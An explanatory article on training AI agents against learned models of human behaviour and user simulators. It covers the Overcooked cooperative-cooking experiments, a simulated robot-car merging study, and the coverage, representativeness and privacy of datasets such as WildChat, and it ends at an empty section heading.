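# Collect, model, plan: how agents are trained against learned models of human behaviour, and where each stage fails

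## What the three stages are and why they are used

Developers often use a learned model of human behaviour to train AI systems that have to work with people, such as game partners, robots, self-driving cars and chat assistants. They collect records of what people do, fit a model that predicts people's behaviour from those records, and then train the system, called the agent, with the model in place of people. The model is called the human model or, when the interaction is a conversation, the user simulator. Researchers began training spoken dialogue systems this way in the late 1990s, and developers of chat assistants have recently adopted the method, using language models as the simulated users.

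Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) give a clear example in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They started with WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024. They trained a language model on the users' side of these conversations to write the user's next message, given the exchange so far and a short statement of what the user wants. A smaller language model served as the assistant and held conversations of up to five exchanges with the simulated user. Two other language models graded each conversation from 0 to 10, and a training algorithm adjusted the assistant to raise the average grade. No real people took part in these conversations, but 283 people used the assistants afterwards in a test.

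Collecting produces a file of situations, each paired with what a person did in it. Modelling turns the file into a program, the model, that also responds to situations not in the file, and planning uses the model to train an agent. The model's responses to situations not in the file are guesses, and the agent's training does not distinguish them from the other responses.

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score called the reward. A state is the situation at one moment (for the assistant, the conversation so far), and an action is what the agent does next (its reply). A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The assistant is a policy, and so is the simulated user, which assigns a probability to each thing the person might write. A rollout is one simulated run of the two together.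 In Suh and colleagues' setup, the full state also includes a statement of what the user wants, which is given to the simulator and the graders but not to the assistant. This is fairly realistic, since people seldom spell out everything they want in an opening message.

### The pipeline in three lines

Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, write the scheme down for robots, and Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, do much the same for chat assistants. With s for the state, a for the agent's action and b for the person's action, a basic version is:

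Collect: D = {(s₁, b₁), (s₂, b₂), …, (sₙ, bₙ)}

Model: θ̂ = the θ that maximises Σᵢ log H(bᵢ | sᵢ; θ)

Plan: π̂ = the π that maximises E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], with a drawn from π(· | s) and b drawn from H(· | s; θ̂)

D is the dataset, H is the human model, and θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers. Fitting means choosing the θ that makes the recorded actions as probable as possible (maximising the likelihood). Jiang and colleagues also allow other fitting objectives, and some of their human models are hand-written rules with a few numbers to set. When the fitting is ordinary supervised learning from recorded situations to recorded actions, it is called behaviour cloning. In the planning line, π is the agent's policy, r is the reward at each step, γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and E is the average over rollouts. The best response to a partner is the policy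 that earns the most reward with that partner. Planning therefore means finding a best response to H, in the hope that it will also suit people.

Suppose an assistant asked ten users a clarifying question, and the records show that seven answered and three left. If p is the model's probability of an answer, the likelihood of these records is p⁷(1 − p)³, which is largest at p = 0.7. Suppose also that the reward is 10 when the user answers the question, 0 when the user leaves, and 6 when the assistant skips the question and replies at once. In rollouts against the model, asking earns 7 on average, so the agent learns to ask. If only half of real users would answer, asking earns 5 on average, and the agent would have done better to reply at once. The fitting and planning were done correctly, but ten users were too few to estimate p accurately.

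The planning algorithm needs no special machinery for the person. In a shared environment the next state s′ depends on both actions, through some probability P(s′ | s, a, b). Once H supplies b, one can average it out:

P′(s′ | s, a) = Σ over b of P(s′ | s, a, b) · H(b | s; θ̂)

This leaves an environment with one agent, where the person's reactions are part of the dynamics, like gravity or friction. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) embedded a cloned human player in a cooking game and trained a partner for it with a standard single-agent algorithm. Suh and colleagues likewise describe the user as the environment's transition function, the rule that determines which state comes next. This is convenient because single-agent methods now apply. But the formula holds H fixed, and real people change what they do as they get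 used to an agent.

### Why real people are replaced

Reinforcement learning takes a great deal of practice. For each kitchen in their game, Carroll and colleagues had about 16 usable recordings of people playing together, totalling some 18,000 timesteps. In the kitchen called Cramped Room, the agent trained for more than three million timesteps, playing a growing share of them with the human model. A test game lasts 400 timesteps, so this is equivalent to more than 7,500 games. Volunteers would probably not play that many, particularly the early ones, when the agent cannot yet cook.

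Expense is only one reason to use a simulator. Jiang and colleagues point out that practice with people is safety-critical in robotics and often ethically constrained, and Suh and colleagues make a similar point about exposing users to undertrained chat models. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes the purpose as improving an assistant before real users encounter it. Phan and colleagues add that human conversations are difficult to reproduce. With a frozen simulator, a developer can test two versions of an agent with the same simulated user.

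Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues (2006), in *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques*, explained why training the dialogue systems of their day required a human model as well as records of people talking to machines. Supervised learning on the records can recover what the old system most often did, which need not be the best thing to do. Estimating the result of every action directly from the records does not work well either, because they contain nothing on actions the old system never tried and cover only a tiny fraction of possible dialogues. One project they cite had on the order of 10⁸⁷ dialogue states, while annotated collections typically held about a thousand dialogues. A simulated user will respond to any action, any number of times, so the agent can try strategies that are not in the records.

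The argument is weaker when the agent tries something new, because the model must then extrapolate people's responses beyond the recorded data. An algorithm searching for reward may favour actions that score well only because the model's predictions are wrong.

### Why self-play is not enough

Developers can also avoid the need for human practice partners through self-play, in which an agent trains with copies of itself and needs no human data. Self-play produced programs that performed impressively against human experts in Go and Dota, even though people are very different from the opponents in training. Carroll and colleagues attribute this success to the games being competitive, and they illustrate their explanation with two small game trees. In each tree, the agent moves left or right, and then the person does.

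In the zero-sum tree, the person loses whatever the agent gains. The agent assumes the person will play perfectly, so it values each branch at its worst outcome and goes right, where the worst outcome is 3. The person then makes a mistake, and the agent gets 7. In general, an agent that picks the branch with the best worst case is guaranteed at least that much reward, and an opponent's mistakes can only raise the reward above that minimum.

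In the shared-reward tree, both players receive the same payoff. The agent again assumes perfect play, so it now values each branch at its best outcome and goes left, where that is 8. Any mistake by the person can then only lower the reward below 8. The person mistakenly goes left as well, and both receive 1, the lowest payoff in the tree.

If the person errs with probability q, the left branch is worth 8(1 − q) + 1·q = 8 − 7q on average. Suppose the right branch is always worth 5. Then the agent should go left only when q is below 3/7, or about 43%. A human model estimates q from data on people, whereas self-play gives a misleading estimate because a well-trained copy of the agent rarely makes the mistake.

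Copies of an agent that train together can also settle on private conventions, which a human partner could miss without playing badly. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can't see their own cards and rely on hints from each other, agents came to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable.

The apparent counterexamples are Dota and the video game Capture the Flag, where mixed teams of people and AI agents performed well. Carroll and colleagues suspect that those teams succeeded more because of the agents' individual skill than because of coordination. This is plausible, but good team results alone can't confirm it. Their cooking experiment tests coordination more directly. Agents trained without human data scored far worse with a simulated human than with copies of themselves, and a study with real people showed the same pattern less strongly.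 They concede that self-play over a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost performance.

### From tables of probabilities to language models

*Reliable LLM-based User Simulator for Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (2024) traces the earliest user simulators to 1997, when Eckert and colleagues proposed a bigram model, which picks the user's next move at random, with probabilities that depend on the system's last move. The simulated user has no fixed goal, so it might ask for a flight to Boston and then confirm one to Denver. *A stochastic model of human-machine interaction for learning dialog strategies* (Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert, 2000) treated a dialogue as a Markov decision process, a chain of states in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action taken. This turned the design of a dialogue system into an optimisation problem.

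For a few years after 1998, several groups estimated the transitions between system states by counting them in logged dialogues, without a user model. The shortage of data was a drawback, and Schatzmann and colleagues report that simulation had become the preferred approach by 2006.

Simulators then relied on hand-written rules for a long time. In the agenda-based simulator, which Schatzmann and others introduced in 2007, each simulated user starts with a random goal that the dialogue system cannot see and keeps a stack, called the agenda, which tracks the conversation as information comes out. This solves the Boston–Denver problem, but someone has to write the rules by hand. Later simulators reduced that work by learning from collections of dialogues, often with neural networks. According to *MUSE* (2026), however, they typically relied on a fixed dialogue workflow and transferred poorly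 to new domains. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) identified the gap between simulated and real users as the major limitation of training dialogue policies in simulation.

Large language models let developers build a user simulator without fitting it to user data. A developer can make a role-playing simulator by instructing a general model to act as a customer with a given request. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) lists recent systems that train agents against language-model users, including SWEET-RL and UserRL (both 2025), as well as several benchmarks that test agents the same way. But general assistants are trained to be helpful and explicit, and they stay that way when they play users. Developers have responded by returning to simulators trained on records of people. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, describe a move towards dedicated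 user models such as UserLM, which was trained on 384,000 real conversations between people and assistants. The simulator of Phan and colleagues at Meta, from October 2026, also learns from users' own reports of why they wrote what they did. After training the simulator, they freeze it and let agents practise against it. Apart from the size of the models, this is the two-phase scheme of the 2006 survey.

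Robotics developed similarly. Jiang and colleagues describe how researchers first wrote rules for human motion and decisions by hand, then used probabilistic models, and later turned to deep generative models that learn from recorded behaviour.

### The difference from reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method for making language models into helpful assistants, follows the same three stages. Developers show people pairs of answers and record which one they prefer, fit a reward model to those preferences, and train the assistant to give answers that the model scores highly. The reward model predicts people's judgements, whereas a human model predicts their behaviour. It usually gives each answer y to a prompt x a score R(x, y), fitted so that σ(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂)) is close to the probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂, where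 σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The reward model doesn't predict what the person would write back, so in the planning line above it supplies r, and the human model supplies b.

Training that stops after a single answer needs only a source of reward, and Suh and colleagues ran this single-turn training as an alternative to simulation. Training on whole simulated conversations also needs something to write the user's messages. In Suh and colleagues' main experiment, a simulator wrote these messages and separate general language models did the grading from a written rubric, so they could swap one simulator for another without changing the grading.

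The separation matters because the two kinds of model go wrong in different ways. A faulty reward model rewards the assistant for answers that people dislike. A faulty human model makes the assistant practise on conversations that real users would not have, even if the grading is sound. The two models are not always separate, however. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* compares rewards from an external judge with rewards from the simulator itself, and in the second case an error in the simulator can distort both the conversation and its grade.

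## A complete run of the pipeline in a cooking game

Carroll and colleagues carried out all three stages in a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which players share a kitchen. Two cooks move around a grid, making and serving onion soup. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 timesteps for the soup to cook, transfer it to a dish and carry it to the serving area. Every soup served earns the team 20 points. At each timestep, a cook moves in one of four directions, stays still, or chooses "interact", whose effect depends on what the cook is facing. Onions and dishes never run out, so the score depends on how well the cooks use their time and avoid getting in each other's way.

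The team built five kitchens, each with its own difficulty, and trained separate models and agents for each one.

| Kitchen | Main difficulty | Recordings kept | Approximate cut-off score | Timesteps over which self-play was phased out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Players collide easily | 16 | 220 | 0.5 to 3 million |
| Asymmetric Advantages | One player is better placed to fill pots, the other to deliver | 17 | 280 | 1 to 7 million |
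| Coordination Ring | Players must circulate without blocking each other | 16 | 150 | 2 to 6 million |
| Forced Coordination | Neither player can serve a soup alone | 12 | 160 | No self-play |
| Counter Circuit | Passing onions over the counter beats carrying them around it | 15 | 180 | 1 to 4 million |

### Collecting: 76 recordings of people

Carroll and colleagues recruited pairs of players on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each recording was meant to last about 1,200 timesteps, three times as long as a test game. They discarded recordings that ended early or scored less than roughly what one person could earn alone. In Cramped Room the cut-off was 220 points, or 11 soups. Filtering by score is a sensible way to remove players who weren't trying, but it also removes very weak players, whom an agent might well meet later.

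Everyone played the kitchens in the same order. A peer reviewer of Carroll and colleagues' draft pointed out that players may have improved as they went, so differences between kitchens could partly reflect practice. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) suggests another possible problem, that the timesteps were too short for people to react. If so, some recorded pauses show only that a player had not yet responded, and a model fitted to them would learn to stand still.

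The researchers randomly divided each kitchen's recordings into two groups and fitted a separate human model to each group. Each recording shows two players, so it supplied two sequences of situations and actions. The researchers trained the agent with the first model, called the clone here, and tested it with the second, the proxy human, which took the place of a person.

### Modelling: a small network and a rule for getting unstuck

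Both models were trained by behaviour cloning, which had done better in preliminary trials than generative adversarial imitation learning. The latter method trains a model until a second network cannot distinguish the model's behaviour from the recorded behaviour.

With so few recordings, a network given the whole kitchen as input could easily have fitted accidental details in them. Carroll and colleagues therefore described each situation with 64 hand-chosen numbers. These included the player's own position and orientation, and the relative positions of the other player, the nearest onion, dish and soup, and the nearest pot in each stage of cooking. A network with two layers of 64 units turned these numbers into probabilities for the six actions. It had no memory of earlier timesteps, so it could not learn a partner's habits during a game.

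The fitted models sometimes repeated an action that had no effect, such as walking into each other. The researchers added a rule that made a model act at random after it had been stuck in one position for three timesteps. As far as they could tell, the rule changed little else. The repair is reasonable, although the random actions come from the programmers, not from the recordings.

They fitted each model five times from different random starting points, then chose one clone and one proxy by hand for each kitchen. They preferred a proxy that scored slightly higher than the clone, because a clone usually plays somewhat worse than the people it copies. When paired with copies of themselves, most of the models scored about as well as an average person in the table's first three kitchens, and significantly worse in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

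### Planning: from self-play to the human model

The agent learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. Its input was a complete description of the kitchen, not the 64 numbers. Early in training it also received small rewards for useful actions such as putting an onion in a pot. These rewards shrank to zero over time, leaving only the points for soups.

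Training with the clone from the start worked badly in most kitchens. A competent clone can make soup by itself, so an unskilled agent receives reward while contributing almost nothing, and it may never learn to cook. Carroll and colleagues avoided this by beginning with self-play and gradually replacing the agent's copy with the clone. In Cramped Room, the share of practice with the clone after t timesteps was

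share(t) = (t − 500,000) / 2,500,000, for t between 500,000 and 3,000,000

The agent first practised entirely through self-play, then gradually shifted to practising only with the clone. Halfway through this shift, at 1.75 million timesteps, it spent half its practice with the clone. The Forced Coordination layout needed no self-play, because a team there earns nothing unless both players work.

The researchers compared the resulting agent, called the human-aware agent below, with a self-play agent, an agent from population-based training, and the clone itself used as an agent. In population-based training, three agents practised with one another, and the worst was periodically replaced with an altered copy of the best. Practising with several partners was meant to prepare an agent for strangers better than practising with only one.

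### Results with the proxy human

To judge these agents, Carroll and colleagues also trained a "gold standard" agent directly with the proxy human. Write J(π, H) for the average score of agent π with partner H, C for the clone and P for the proxy. The cost of having trained with the wrong human model is then

cost = J(best response to P, P) − J(best response to C, P)

The first term is the highest score any agent could reach with the proxy, provided training finds the true best response. This comparison separates two reasons for a low score, because a clumsy partner limits every agent, including the gold standard, while a mistaken model of the partner affects only the agent trained with it.

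When paired with the proxy, the self-play and population-trained agents struggled to match even the clone, which had not been trained to earn reward. The human-aware agent did better than all three and came closer to the gold standard. A reviewer of Carroll and colleagues' draft doubted that the clone was a suitable baseline, since a good partner need not act as a person would. But the comparison still shows that practising with a human model works better than only copying people.

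*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) shows how much self-play agents' scores in these kitchens depend on having familiar partners. Over ten training runs, ordinary self-play agents averaged 287 points in Coordination Ring with the partners they had trained with, and 41 with agents from other runs. The average fell from 158 to 32 in Counter Circuit and from 253 to 187 in Cramped Room. Lack of skill cannot explain the drop, because the unfamiliar partners had learned by the same method and scored just as well with their own copies.

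Training also did not always find a best response. In one of the two possible player arrangements in Asymmetric Advantages, an AI agent paired with the proxy outscored two AI agents playing together. Carroll and colleagues suspect that the proxy's side of the kitchen is hard to learn by reinforcement learning. An agent can therefore score poorly even when its human model is good.

### Why the search-based planner got stuck

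The researchers also tried agents that search for a plan during the game instead of learning a policy beforehand. This was computationally feasible in only two of the kitchens. One planner worked out the best plan for both cooks, carried out its own first action, and planned again after seeing what its partner did. Two such planners outscored a pair of self-play agents, but the score fell sharply when one planner was paired with the proxy. Much of the drop seemed to occur because the plans required the partner to move optimally, and people are much slower.

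A second planner used a human model to predict the actions of its partner, the proxy. It did well when the model was the proxy itself, but often scored little or nothing when the model was the clone.

The difference comes from how the search handled probabilities. If a human model assigns 40% to moving left, 35% to moving right and 25% to waiting, a full search must follow all three possibilities, and the number of branches multiplies at every timestep. Carroll and colleagues kept only the most probable action, treated it as certain, and made the proxy deterministic in the same way. A planner that used the proxy as its model therefore always predicted correctly. With the clone, a small difference in probabilities could change which action was most probable, and the planner's prediction for that situation would then be completely wrong.

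Suppose two cooks meet in a passage two squares wide. The clone's most probable action is to keep to its lane, so the planner changes lanes to pass. The proxy's most probable action is to change lanes too, and they meet again on the other side. If the models also disagree there, the next step returns both cooks to where they started. Planning again doesn't help, because the same situation and model produce the same plan, so the cooks go back and forth until the game ends. If the proxy instead kept to its lane one time in ten, the chance that they were still stuck after 20 attempts would be 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

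Loops like this often lasted for the rest of a run. The planning tests covered only 100 timesteps, and the researchers multiplied the scores by four to compare them with full games. This probably made the planner look better than it was. If it got stuck at timestep 60, the scaled score would reflect 240 productive timesteps, but a full game would have had only 60.

The human-aware agent had trained with a clone that sampled its actions from the fitted probabilities, so the agent also encountered the second and third most likely actions and had to learn how to respond to them. The clone was imperfect in both experiments, but its errors hurt performance far more when the planner treated the clone's most likely action as certain.

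### Results with real people

For the final test, 60 people recruited on Mechanical Turk each played all five kitchens with one type of agent: self-play, population-trained or human-aware. Teams with the human-aware agent scored higher than the others in three kitchens and about the same as the better alternative in the other two. Across all five kitchens, the human-aware agent's advantage was statistically significant against both the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population-trained agent (p < .01), but a reviewer noted that the error bars in the draft were clearly separated in only two kitchens.

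The results by kitchen roughly follow the quality of the earlier stages:

- In Cramped Room, Coordination Ring and one arrangement of Asymmetric Advantages, the clone was good and training went well. Teams of a person and the human-aware agent scored higher there than pairs of people did.
- In the other arrangement of Asymmetric Advantages, training went poorly, and the agent left most of the hard work to its partner.
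- In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, the clone was a poor model of people, and the human-aware agent had little or no advantage.

Carroll and colleagues offer this account as speculation, and five kitchens are too few to test it properly. But the agent outscored pairs of people, which is impressive because its human model was learned from recordings of such pairs, and an agent that only imitates people seldom does better than they do.

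These figures leave out 41 of the 300 planned games. In some, the person did nothing or the game ended early. In many others, the person mostly watched the agent or got in its way, perhaps to see how it would react, since participants knew that their partner was an AI. The researchers identified these games by inspection after collecting the data. They removed similar numbers for each type of agent (11 for self-play and 15 for each of the others), so the choice probably didn't favour one of them much. With the uncooperative games put back, the advantage over the population-trained agent remained significant, but the advantage over self-play narrowly missed significance (p = .06). Real users also test an AI's limits, and recordings of people playing with people contain little of this behaviour.

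The human-aware agent's advantage was smaller with people than with the proxy, perhaps partly because people can learn. In Cramped Room, the self-play agent kept trying to carry soup by one route even when a person stood in the way, and people learned to move aside, which the proxy could not do. The comparison is also inexact, because the researchers improved the training settings after the user study and updated only the simulated results.

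Differences in how the agents played may explain why the human-aware agent was easier to work with. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agent used only the top pot and would wait there for soup while the person filled the bottom one, whereas the human-aware agent used both. In Coordination Ring, the self-play and population-trained agents usually stuck to one direction of travel and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. The human-aware agent took the shortest path when fetching soup but tended to adapt to the person's route when carrying onions.

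Carroll and colleagues also measured how well each policy predicted what the participants did. The loss for each action was −ln p, where p is the probability that the policy gave to it. The loss is about 0.7 for an action given a probability of one half, and 4.6 for one given 1 in 100. The clone and the proxy predicted people fairly well, but the self-play and population-trained agents did so poorly. A self-play agent's own policy served as its human model during training, so it had trained with a poor model of people. The true difference was larger than the reported one, because the researchers raised very low probabilities to 0.001, which mostly reduced the losses of agents that had given almost no probability to what people did.

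### Human data or just more variety?

The clone acts more erratically than a self-play partner, so it leads the agent into a wider variety of situations. Perhaps the agent benefited from that variety and not from the clone's resemblance to people. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely for two reasons. Population-based training should also make agents more robust, yet it failed in the same way, and planners can start from any situation but showed the same broad pattern. The first argument is weak, since a population of three agents with the same network design offers little variety. A more direct test would train an agent with a partner as erratic as the clone but not fitted to people.

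*OvercookedV2* (2025) later gave the variety explanation more support. It compared ordinary self-play agents with agents trained on additional situations. In some kitchens, certain pairs of ordinary agents from separate runs averaged less than one delivery, while every pair trained on the additional situations did well. These were pairs of AI agents, so the result doesn't show how much human data would add when the partner is a person.

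Carroll and colleagues had also proposed testing whether one agent could be trained on arbitrary kitchens. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) cite a 2025 study in which self-play across many kitchens produced agents that worked well with people. They count more than 700 papers that use Overcooked to study coordination with unfamiliar partners. Their own experiments still include proxy humans fitted to the 2019 recordings, with about 70% of the data for training and 30% for testing. That leaves three recordings for building the test partner in Forced Coordination.

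## Collecting the data: which situations it covers

Carroll and colleagues recorded people playing with people because the agent they wanted to train did not exist yet. Most developers are in the same position. Their data can show how people act alone, with each other or with an older agent, but not how people respond to the newly trained agent. If that agent behaves differently from the partners in the recordings, it leads people into situations that the recordings seldom contain, where the human model's predictions are largely guesses. This difference between the situations in the data and those in actual use is called distribution shift.

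An ordinary accuracy test can miss the problem. A human model's average error is

average error = Σ over s of d(s) · e(s)

where d(s) is the share of time spent in situation s, and e(s) is the model's error rate in that situation. Suppose a model of drivers is wrong 2% of the time in routine traffic and 40% of the time when another car cuts in closely. If close merges make up 2% of the recordings, the average error on held-out recordings is 0.98 × 2% + 0.02 × 40%, or about 2.8%. With a new robot car that spends 30% of its time in close merges, the average error is 13.4%, although neither the model nor the drivers have changed. Errors can also grow over the course of a rollout, which the next section explains.

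### What each kind of recording shows

The simplest recordings show people acting alone. A recording of someone driving on an empty road shows their preferred speed and how steadily they keep to their lane, but not whether they would brake for a car that cuts in.

Recordings of two people also capture how they react to each other. For *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), DeepMind's Interactive Agents Group recorded 610,608 episodes of up to two minutes each in a virtual playroom full of toys and furniture. In each episode, one person, the setter, gave an instruction or asked a question, and another, the solver, carried it out or answered.

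The team also steered what the recordings covered by giving most setters one of 24 basic prompts, such as asking the other player to bring something, and sometimes a modifier, such as referring to objects by colour. The setters produced 320,144 different utterances. Prompts like these widen the range of requests, but the recordings can't show how people react to a clumsy robot, because the solver was a competent person.

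People may also treat an agent differently from a person. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) pooled 146 studies that compared the two. People behaved less generously towards agents, for example by sharing less money in economic games, but their trust, their alignment with the partner and their task performance were about the same. Recordings of people with people are therefore probably a better guide to how someone will coordinate with an agent than to how generously they will treat it. However, the studies matched the agent's performance to the human partner's, so they don't cover reactions to agents that are much clumsier or more skilled than a person. People's expectations differ too, since participants in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) predicted other people's choices substantially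 more accurately than a generative AI's.

Recordings of people interacting with an agent avoid some of these problems. For *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the DeepMind team paired human setters with an agent trained by behaviour cloning on separate recordings of people interacting with each other. The resulting recordings can show how people respond when an agent misunderstands them, but they only cover responses to that agent, and its successor will make different mistakes.

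The team also recorded episodes in which a second person watched the agent, took control of its body when it was failing, and handed control back after helping. The software logged who was in control at each moment. Takeovers show where the agent goes wrong and how a person would recover from there, which recordings of two competent people seldom do. But a takeover cuts the failure short, so the recording doesn't show whether the setter would have repeated the instruction, rephrased it or given up. Takeover data are therefore more useful for training the agent than for modelling the person it works with.

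To train an improved agent, the team mostly replayed the setters' recorded behaviour, which could not respond to the agent, for example by answering a clarifying question. They also tried cloning the setters and training an agent with the clones. Agents trained either way did equally well with live people and on a set of easier test scenarios. On scenarios where people had deliberately challenged an agent, the agents trained with clones did worse. Perhaps the clones mostly gave typical instructions, so the agents got too little practice with difficult ones.

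### A robot car that needs the other driver to make room

*On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) compared several kinds of data in a simulated driving task. A robot car starts in the middle lane of a three-lane road, ahead of a human-driven car. Two trucks block the middle and right lanes further on. The robot does best by merging into the left lane in front of the person, who will make room for it. If it waits for the person to pass, it makes much less progress and earns considerably less reward. A good plan therefore depends on predicting how the driver will react to the robot's move.

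The driver was a computer program that planned five steps ahead. It balanced forward progress against getting too close to the other car, straying towards the lane edges or off the road, and accelerating or turning too sharply. It also received the robot's plan in advance.

Four of the five methods used a human model to choose the robot's plan:

robot's plan = the u that maximises R(u, f(u))

Here u is a possible plan for the robot, f(u) is the driver's predicted response to it, and R is the robot's total reward over the next few steps. The robot carried out the first action of the best plan, observed the driver and planned again. All four human models started from data on the driver alone on the road, which covered lane-keeping and speed but not making room.

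| Method | Human model | Further data | Result in the merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Neural network | The driver near a car following various set paths | No clear improvement |
| On-policy | Neural network, refitted repeatedly | The driver with the current robot | No clear improvement |
| Idealised | Neural network, refitted repeatedly | On-policy data mixed with data from an ideal robot | High reward, with about ten times as much data as theory of mind |
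| Theory of mind | A reward function with unknown weights | The same kind of data as the offline network | High reward with the least data |
| Model-free | None | Trial and error with the driver | Far lower reward, despite several orders of magnitude more data |

In the offline data, another car affected the driver only mildly, but the merge required a strong effect. The neural network did not extrapolate from mild effects to strong ones.

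The theory-of-mind model could do so because it assumed more about the driver. In psychology, a theory of mind is a set of assumptions about how someone else makes decisions. This model assumed that the driver maximises a weighted sum of known features, such as progress and distance from other cars, so the robot only had to estimate the weights from the recordings. This method is called inverse reinforcement learning.

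A simplified example shows why this helps. Suppose a driver slows down by w · exp(−d²/200) metres per second when another car is d metres away. In the recordings, the other car was never closer than 20 metres, and at that distance the driver slowed by 0.27 metres per second, which gives w = 2. At 5 metres, the formula predicts a slowdown of about 1.8 metres per second, more than six times the largest in the recordings. Little in the recordings would lead a network without the formula to predict such a large reaction. But the extra information comes from the formula, so if its shape is wrong, the prediction could be badly wrong too.

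The failure of on-policy data is harder to explain, since these data come from the robot's own encounters with the driver. The robot probably explores too little. If the model predicts that the driver won't make room, the planner avoids merging. The new recordings then don't show the driver making room, so refitting barely changes the prediction.

Idealised data break this circle by showing how the driver responds to a robot that already merges well. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that this is a kind of cheating, because a developer who had such a robot would not need to train one. They argue that people sometimes already do what an ideal robot should, so recordings of people interacting with each other could serve the same purpose. Merging may be one of these cases, if drivers make room for a robot as readily as for a person.

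The result for on-policy data also depends on the task. In an earlier version of the study, where the robot started behind the driver and had to get past, the on-policy network almost matched the theory-of-mind model, though it needed about 100 times as much data. The researchers replaced this task after realising that most wrong predictions had the driver moving out of the robot's lane. Those predictions still led to the right plan, so a task like this can make a human model look better than it is.

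### When the assumptions about the driver were wrong

In the first comparison, the theory-of-mind model had a large advantage because the simulated driver followed exactly the decision rule built into the model. Swamy and colleagues therefore changed the driver. One version had blind spots, another planned only one step ahead, and another could accelerate and turn only half as sharply. A "panicking" driver drove slowly and stopped whenever another car came within two car lengths behind it.

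In the merging task, the theory-of-mind model usually still led to more reward than the neural networks, but partly by luck. It wrongly predicted that an aggressive driver would slow down a lot. The planner considered only the next few steps, and the error made merging look worthwhile over those steps. Merging then happened to increase the reward over the whole drive. With a real driver who didn't slow down, the same error could cause a collision.

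Wrong assumptions did more harm in the earlier overtaking task. When the driver planned only one step ahead, the theory-of-mind robot stopped improving after about 250 samples. The robot with the on-policy network was doing better by about 500 samples and levelled off at around 1,000. With the panicking driver, the theory-of-mind robot barely squeezed past the stopped car, while the on-policy robot learned to change lanes and pass at full speed. These results fit the usual trade-off, in which built-in assumptions help most when data are scarce and a flexible model can do better once it has enough relevant data.

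Swamy and colleagues describe their results as a few data points based on hypothetical human behaviour. The experiment shows that a network trained on plenty of data can still fail if the data doesn't cover the right situations. It can't show how often real drivers would make room, or which of the altered drivers resembles them most.

### Who is in the data

A collection can also miss kinds of people. One example is WildChat, the source of Suh and colleagues' simulated users. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected *WildChat* by offering free access to OpenAI's models on a public website to anyone who agreed to have their conversations published. The release contains 1,039,785 conversations from about 205,000 internet addresses, recorded over almost 13 months from April 2023.

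GPT-3.5 Turbo was the assistant in 76% of the conversations and GPT-4 in the rest. A simulator fitted to these conversations learns how people responded to those models' typical behaviour and mistakes, so it may poorly predict how people would treat a much more capable assistant. The assistants also changed during the collection. The share of toxic replies fell sharply after June 2023, which Zhao and colleagues attribute mainly to an update by OpenAI.

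The website was on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing machine-learning models, and links to it circulated on Reddit, so Zhao and colleagues suspected that many users worked in computing. It required no account, and they thought this anonymity might attract people wanting to discuss topics they would avoid elsewhere. At least one of two automatic tools flagged about 10% of users' messages as toxic. *Trust No Bot* (2024) likewise warns that the way WildChat was offered may have encouraged sensitive or disallowed uses.

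Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, checked how typical these users are. They compared a later, larger release of WildChat with conversations from about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Among the least active users, programming made up 14.5% of conversations in WildChat and 5.1% in Copilot, while creative writing made up 21.6% and 3.5%, respectively. WildChat users most resembled Copilot's heaviest users. The later part of WildChat also contains many messages built from identical templates, apparently sent by software, and a simulator fitted to them would learn to imitate automated messages. Copilot isn't a neutral standard, since it is also only one product, but the differences are large.

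Some experts are probably missing from WildChat. A lawyer or engineer who has a paid account or an employer's assistant has little reason to use a free website that publishes conversations. Heavy users may be skilled at writing prompts without being experts in the subjects they ask about.

A dataset can go out of date even if the people in it keep their habits. Hicke and Tomlinson found that individual Copilot users changed little over six months in 2024, but newcomers used the assistant differently. Simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of tasks. A simulator fitted to the first users would have represented later users less well.

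Records from several assistants would reduce the dependence on one product. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) points to LMSYS-Chat-1M, which contains a million conversations with 25 models but less information about the users than WildChat.

### Privacy and consent

Zhao and colleagues asked users for consent twice, the second time specifically for publication. They used software to remove names, phone numbers and other identifying details, and published internet addresses only in scrambled form. The software can still miss some of the private information people reveal. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) argues that ethical questions remain even though the second consent notice was clear.

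Privacy also limits what researchers can study. AI companies hold most records of people using assistants and seldom share them, so outside researchers often depend on volunteers' conversations. Hicke and Tomlinson, for example, could not release their Copilot data. WildChat's scrambled IP addresses also make it difficult to follow one person over time, because people change networks and several people may share an address. This makes the dataset less useful for modelling how someone gets used to an assistant.

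### Filling the gaps on purpose

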